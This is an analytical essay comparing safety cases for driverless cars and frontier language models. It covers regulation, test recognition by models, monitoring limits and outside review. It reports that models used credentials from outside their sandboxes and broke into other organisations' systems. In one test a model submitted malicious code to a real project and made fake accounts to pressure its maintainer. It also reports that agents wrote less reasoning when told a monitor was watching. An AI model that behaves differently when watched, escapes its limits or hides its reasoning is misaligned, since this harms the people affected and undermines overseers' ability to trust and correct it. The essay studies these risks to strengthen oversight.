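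The law firm that investigated Cruise had access to internal messages, but its investigation came after the harm and examined how the company had dealt with regulators after one crash. Such an investigation can reveal dishonesty that an audit of procedures would miss, but it cannot replace a technical review before launch.

To judge any of these reviews, it helps to know who chose the scope, which release the reviewers examined, whether they could request records the company hadn't offered, and what the company had to change because of their findings. If an auditor reports no problems in a case with hundreds of claims, either the case is exceptionally good or the review wasn't thorough. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws in the argument, which gives them a reason to report problems.

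### What the law requires

*Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, contrasts Europe, where regulators approve vehicles before sale, with the United States, where manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. It adds that people often overstate the difference. NHTSA finds it easier to investigate defects and order recalls than to write new rules, so it tends to examine a company's evidence most closely after deployment.

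The article illustrates the two attitudes with an example from a UN forum in 2022, where American and European delegates both accepted a sentence about taking scientific evidence into account when introducing new road technology. The Americans took it to mean that regulation should follow real-world data, and the Europeans that regulation should come first.

| Where | Duty to produce or audit a safety case | Status |
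|---|---|---|
| UN, 1958 agreement | The safety case is central to approval, and an authority assesses it | Adopted June 2026, with the objection period open until late January 2027 |
| UN, global technical regulation | Same basic approach, but each country has to put it into national law | Adopted June 2026 |
| European Union | The manufacturer documents its safety argument, and the approval authority examines it | In force since 2022, amended in 2026 |
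| United Kingdom | The Automated Vehicles Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations | Became law in May 2024, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| United States, NHTSA | A voluntary programme would include independent assessment of companies' safety processes | Proposed January 2025 |
| United States, Congress | The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case | Bill introduced in early 2026 |

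The United States belongs to the agreement behind the global regulation but not to the 1958 agreement. The new UN rules therefore don't require an American company to submit a safety case at home unless the government adds that requirement to its own rules.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard: self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a company must be responsible for how it drives. Regulations will determine how demanding the review is, including what evidence the company must submit and whether someone outside the company must check it.

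A duty to produce a safety case is much weaker than a duty to have someone test it. Under self-certification, a company could meet the first duty with a document that no outsider reads. Beuse and Lieu fear that safety cases could become a formality, which is most likely where the law requires the document but gives nobody the time, expertise and access to challenge it.

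## Why test evidence is harder to trust for language models

The most capable language models, which are networks trained on enormous amounts of text, may behave differently when they are being tested, whereas a driverless car brakes the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A language model processes a test like any other input, and its written reasoning may include a guess that the task is a test. Companies increasingly use these models as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so if they behave differently in use than in tests, they could do real damage.

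### No operating domain and no mileage

Kläs and colleagues could assume that their stop-sign detector always failed outside Germany because they knew Germany's borders. Nobody can define a similar boundary for the uses of a general-purpose language model, which may summarise contracts, write code and manage a company's servers.

Developers instead build the safety case around particular harms. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the main claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They support it by arguing that the model wouldn't make conventional attacks easier and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Three types of argument are common for claims like this. An inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model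 wouldn't cause the harm even though it could.

Inability arguments weaken as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic offers the model to vetted customers as Mythos and, with stricter safeguards, to everyone else as Fable. For cyber harm, the safety case therefore has to rely mostly on control and trustworthiness, which both depend on how the model behaves when it could do harm.

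Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. The part on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which is the side condition that Bloomfield and Rushby want every case to state. A car company can compare its list of dangers with decades of crash records, but an AI company has few past disasters to use for this comparison.

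Rates of harm are also harder to measure for language models. Miles roughly measure how much driving a fleet has done, but requests are a poorer measure of a language model's use because one may take a second and another a day. Many harms also leave no equivalent of a police report. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a harmful action. The classical bound then gives 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful actions is below about three in 10,000. If customers run ten million similar tasks a day, that result is compatible with up to about 3,000 harmful actions a day.

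### When the model recognises the test

Relying on test results assumes that the model treats a test like any other task. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

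The figure makes Anthropic's results much harder to interpret, although a model can consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

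Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *a* its violation rate in those scenarios, and *u* its rate in the others. The observed rate is

r = s × a + (1 − s) × u

A safety case needs *u*, because most real work isn't a test, but the test measures only r. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios too and never broke the limits in any of them. All the violations would then fall in the remaining 4%, and *u* would be 3.1/4, or about 78%. The highest possible *u* depends heavily on *s*:

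| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest violation rate in the others |
|---|---|
| 43% | 5% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

These are worst cases, and there is no evidence that the true rate is near 78%. If the model reasons that nothing in a test is real, suspicion might make violations *more* common, and *u* could then be close to zero. The sandbox result alone isn't enough to tell which of these possibilities is true, so the drop from 39% to 3.1% may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

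Anthropic has tried to measure test recognition from a model's internal activity, using a method described in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

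This is more useful than counting how often the model writes that it is being tested, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. A transcript could get the same score whether awareness made the model more careful or more reckless. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to vary the awareness while keeping the task the same, then compare violations.

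Opus 5.5's published sandbox violation rate of 3.3% was almost the same as Mythos 5.2's, although Opus 5.5 scored seven points lower on awareness. If the models did well only because they recognized the tests, we would expect their violation rates to differ more. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only two models and two separate sets of tests.

There is more direct evidence that observation can change what a model does. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching, 凤凰网 reports. The experiment varied what the agents were told about monitoring, but it measured the amount of reasoning, not harmful conduct.

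### The release that OpenAI shelved

A model's ability to recognize tests weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. If a model behaves badly even when it may suspect it is being tested, the developer has found a real problem, regardless of how the model would behave elsewhere.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

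This decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a commercially important release. Waymo has also reported blocked deployments but did not name the releases. OpenAI's decision is much weaker evidence that its tests would stop every model that should be stopped, since a model that behaved well only during testing might have passed.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If engineers used the failed tests to guide the repair, the new model's passing them would be weak evidence, as it is for a pedestrian detector. New tests would give better evidence, unless the model recognised those as tests too.

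### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to general releases. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that it found no real-world harm.

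Nine of the 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate also comes from one hacking exercise with the safeguards off, so nobody can convert it into a rate for ordinary customers.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise behind the July incident as a simulation and ran it again. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. This happened to be true in the replays but had been false in July.

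The replays make it less convincing that the model was simply mistaken about where it was. UK AISI found that telling the model the target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't lower the attack rate. The model also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. I. J. Good's question leads to the same conclusion, because a model that respects other people's systems should rarely attack, whether it believes the target is real or simulated.

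Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the improvement. More replays of the same kind are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the models may recognize those as tests too.

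One response is to make tests look more like real work. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments, using Petri, an open-source testing program. It has also simulated work inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research they were asked to help with. UK AISI ran these tests on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and on two older models.

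Tests can only be made so realistic, because the most realistic test uses real systems and can harm real people. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But if a test is made too safe, the model may easily recognise it as a test.

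### Monitoring models in use

Evidence from real use does not depend on how closely a test resembles real use. Before Anthropic gave its staff wider use of Mythos Preview as an agent, it ran a new 24-hour alignment review. That is a short time to test a system that may work on one task for many hours. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

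A common way to monitor an agent is to have a second model read its actions, and often the reasoning it writes while planning them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and forecast that oversight would become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December, AISI's testing indicated that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

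Without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best for a model was about six minutes, 凤凰网 reports. A monitor that relies on written reasoning therefore has less evidence when the harmful part of a task is short. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figure for how often models leave content out without being told to. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

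A clean monitoring record needs the same scrutiny as a clean crash record. Anthropic's first scan for incidents like the four above covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission while assembling records to share with METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident in the missed transcripts. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage flagged. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

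The wider search is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents doesn't establish that it would find nearly all unknown ones. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic could better estimate the search's detection rate by planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it found. Treating four in 481 million as the failure rate would also understate how often the model breaks into something when it can, because most of those transcripts gave it no opportunity to do so.

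The timing of monitoring also matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* distinguishes monitoring that reviews transcripts afterwards from measures that block an action before it happens, and it assesses reversible and irreversible harms separately. A review the next morning may be soon enough to undo a bad change to a program, but it can't recover data that an agent has already made public.

### Keeping the case up to date

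A safety case for a frontier model, one of the most advanced available, has to combine all these kinds of evidence. It needs very high confidence in each part, and also an account of what confidence in the whole would mean. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in the whole with confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, it is reasonable to be 95% confident in the next one. The 95% is a measure of the forecaster's record, separate from the forecast of sun. By that standard, confidence in a developer's rating of "low risk" should depend on how accurate the developer's earlier ratings proved, and there are few of them.

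One way to gain confidence is to claim less. A company could claim that the chance of cyber harm above a stated cost is no more than some percentage, rather than that there is no unacceptable risk. But someone would have to justify the percentage, and without a count of past harms it would rest largely on judgment. Another way to gain confidence is to support the same claim with several different arguments, so that a flaw in one doesn't undermine the others.

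Anthropic supports its claim that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed with separate arguments from experience with earlier models, from training processes that researchers designed to produce bad models, from the training of the models in question, and from its alignment tests. These arguments reinforce one another only to the extent that they can fail separately. If earlier models also recognised their tests, the arguments from earlier models and from alignment tests may share a weakness. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe".

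Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, how much it would damage the logic, how likely it is to be valid, and how much work it would take to resolve. For any trustworthiness argument, the possibility that the model recognizes when it is being tested should rank near the top.

In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain, according to the Mythos 5.1 system card. Mythos 5.2 followed about ten weeks later and kept the "low" rating. A safety case should respond to bad news in this way, but a reader can't tell how bad the news would have to be to stop a release.

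Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticizes Anthropic's risk thresholds in general for lacking an acceptance criterion, without which a series of small increases could each seem tolerable. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed the next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what number would have crossed it. He also tentatively accepts that misalignment risk is low.

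Outside review has been uneven. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review of that part of the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The August report also includes a review by Claude. Claude may well spot mistakes in the argument, but its approval is weak evidence that it is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy model could approve the report too.

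The Institute for Security and Technology wants the main effort to shift from pre-release tests to staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Under repeated authorisation, permission to operate would lapse unless the developer justified it again with recent evidence, which would suit models that change every few months. It would still depend on monitors that can detect what the model is doing, and AISI finds that this ability is getting weaker.

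### Lessons from driverless cars

Staged deployment can limit the harm from a bad release of a language model, as it does for a taxi fleet. It works less well if the model's behaviour depends on how closely people are watching, because early stages usually have the most monitoring. Version records and thresholds set in advance apply to language models with little change, as does the warning about evidence from earlier releases.

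Barrett and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 for cars and a similar standard for aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. They knew of no equivalent for frontier AI, so each developer decides for itself how much is enough.

Restrictions are also harder to enforce on language models. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways and confirm it on a map. Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, programs meant to recognise dangerous requests, which sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic maintains its safeguards are as strong. Both can be true if most of the requests it no longer blocks were harmless, but checking that requires someone to judge a sample of them.

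The largest difference is who holds the records. Police, insurers and school districts all record some of what driverless cars do, so researchers could check Waymo's claims without relying entirely on Waymo. Most of the comparable evidence about a language model is in its developer's logs, so outside reviewers need access to those logs even more than they need access to a driverless car company's.
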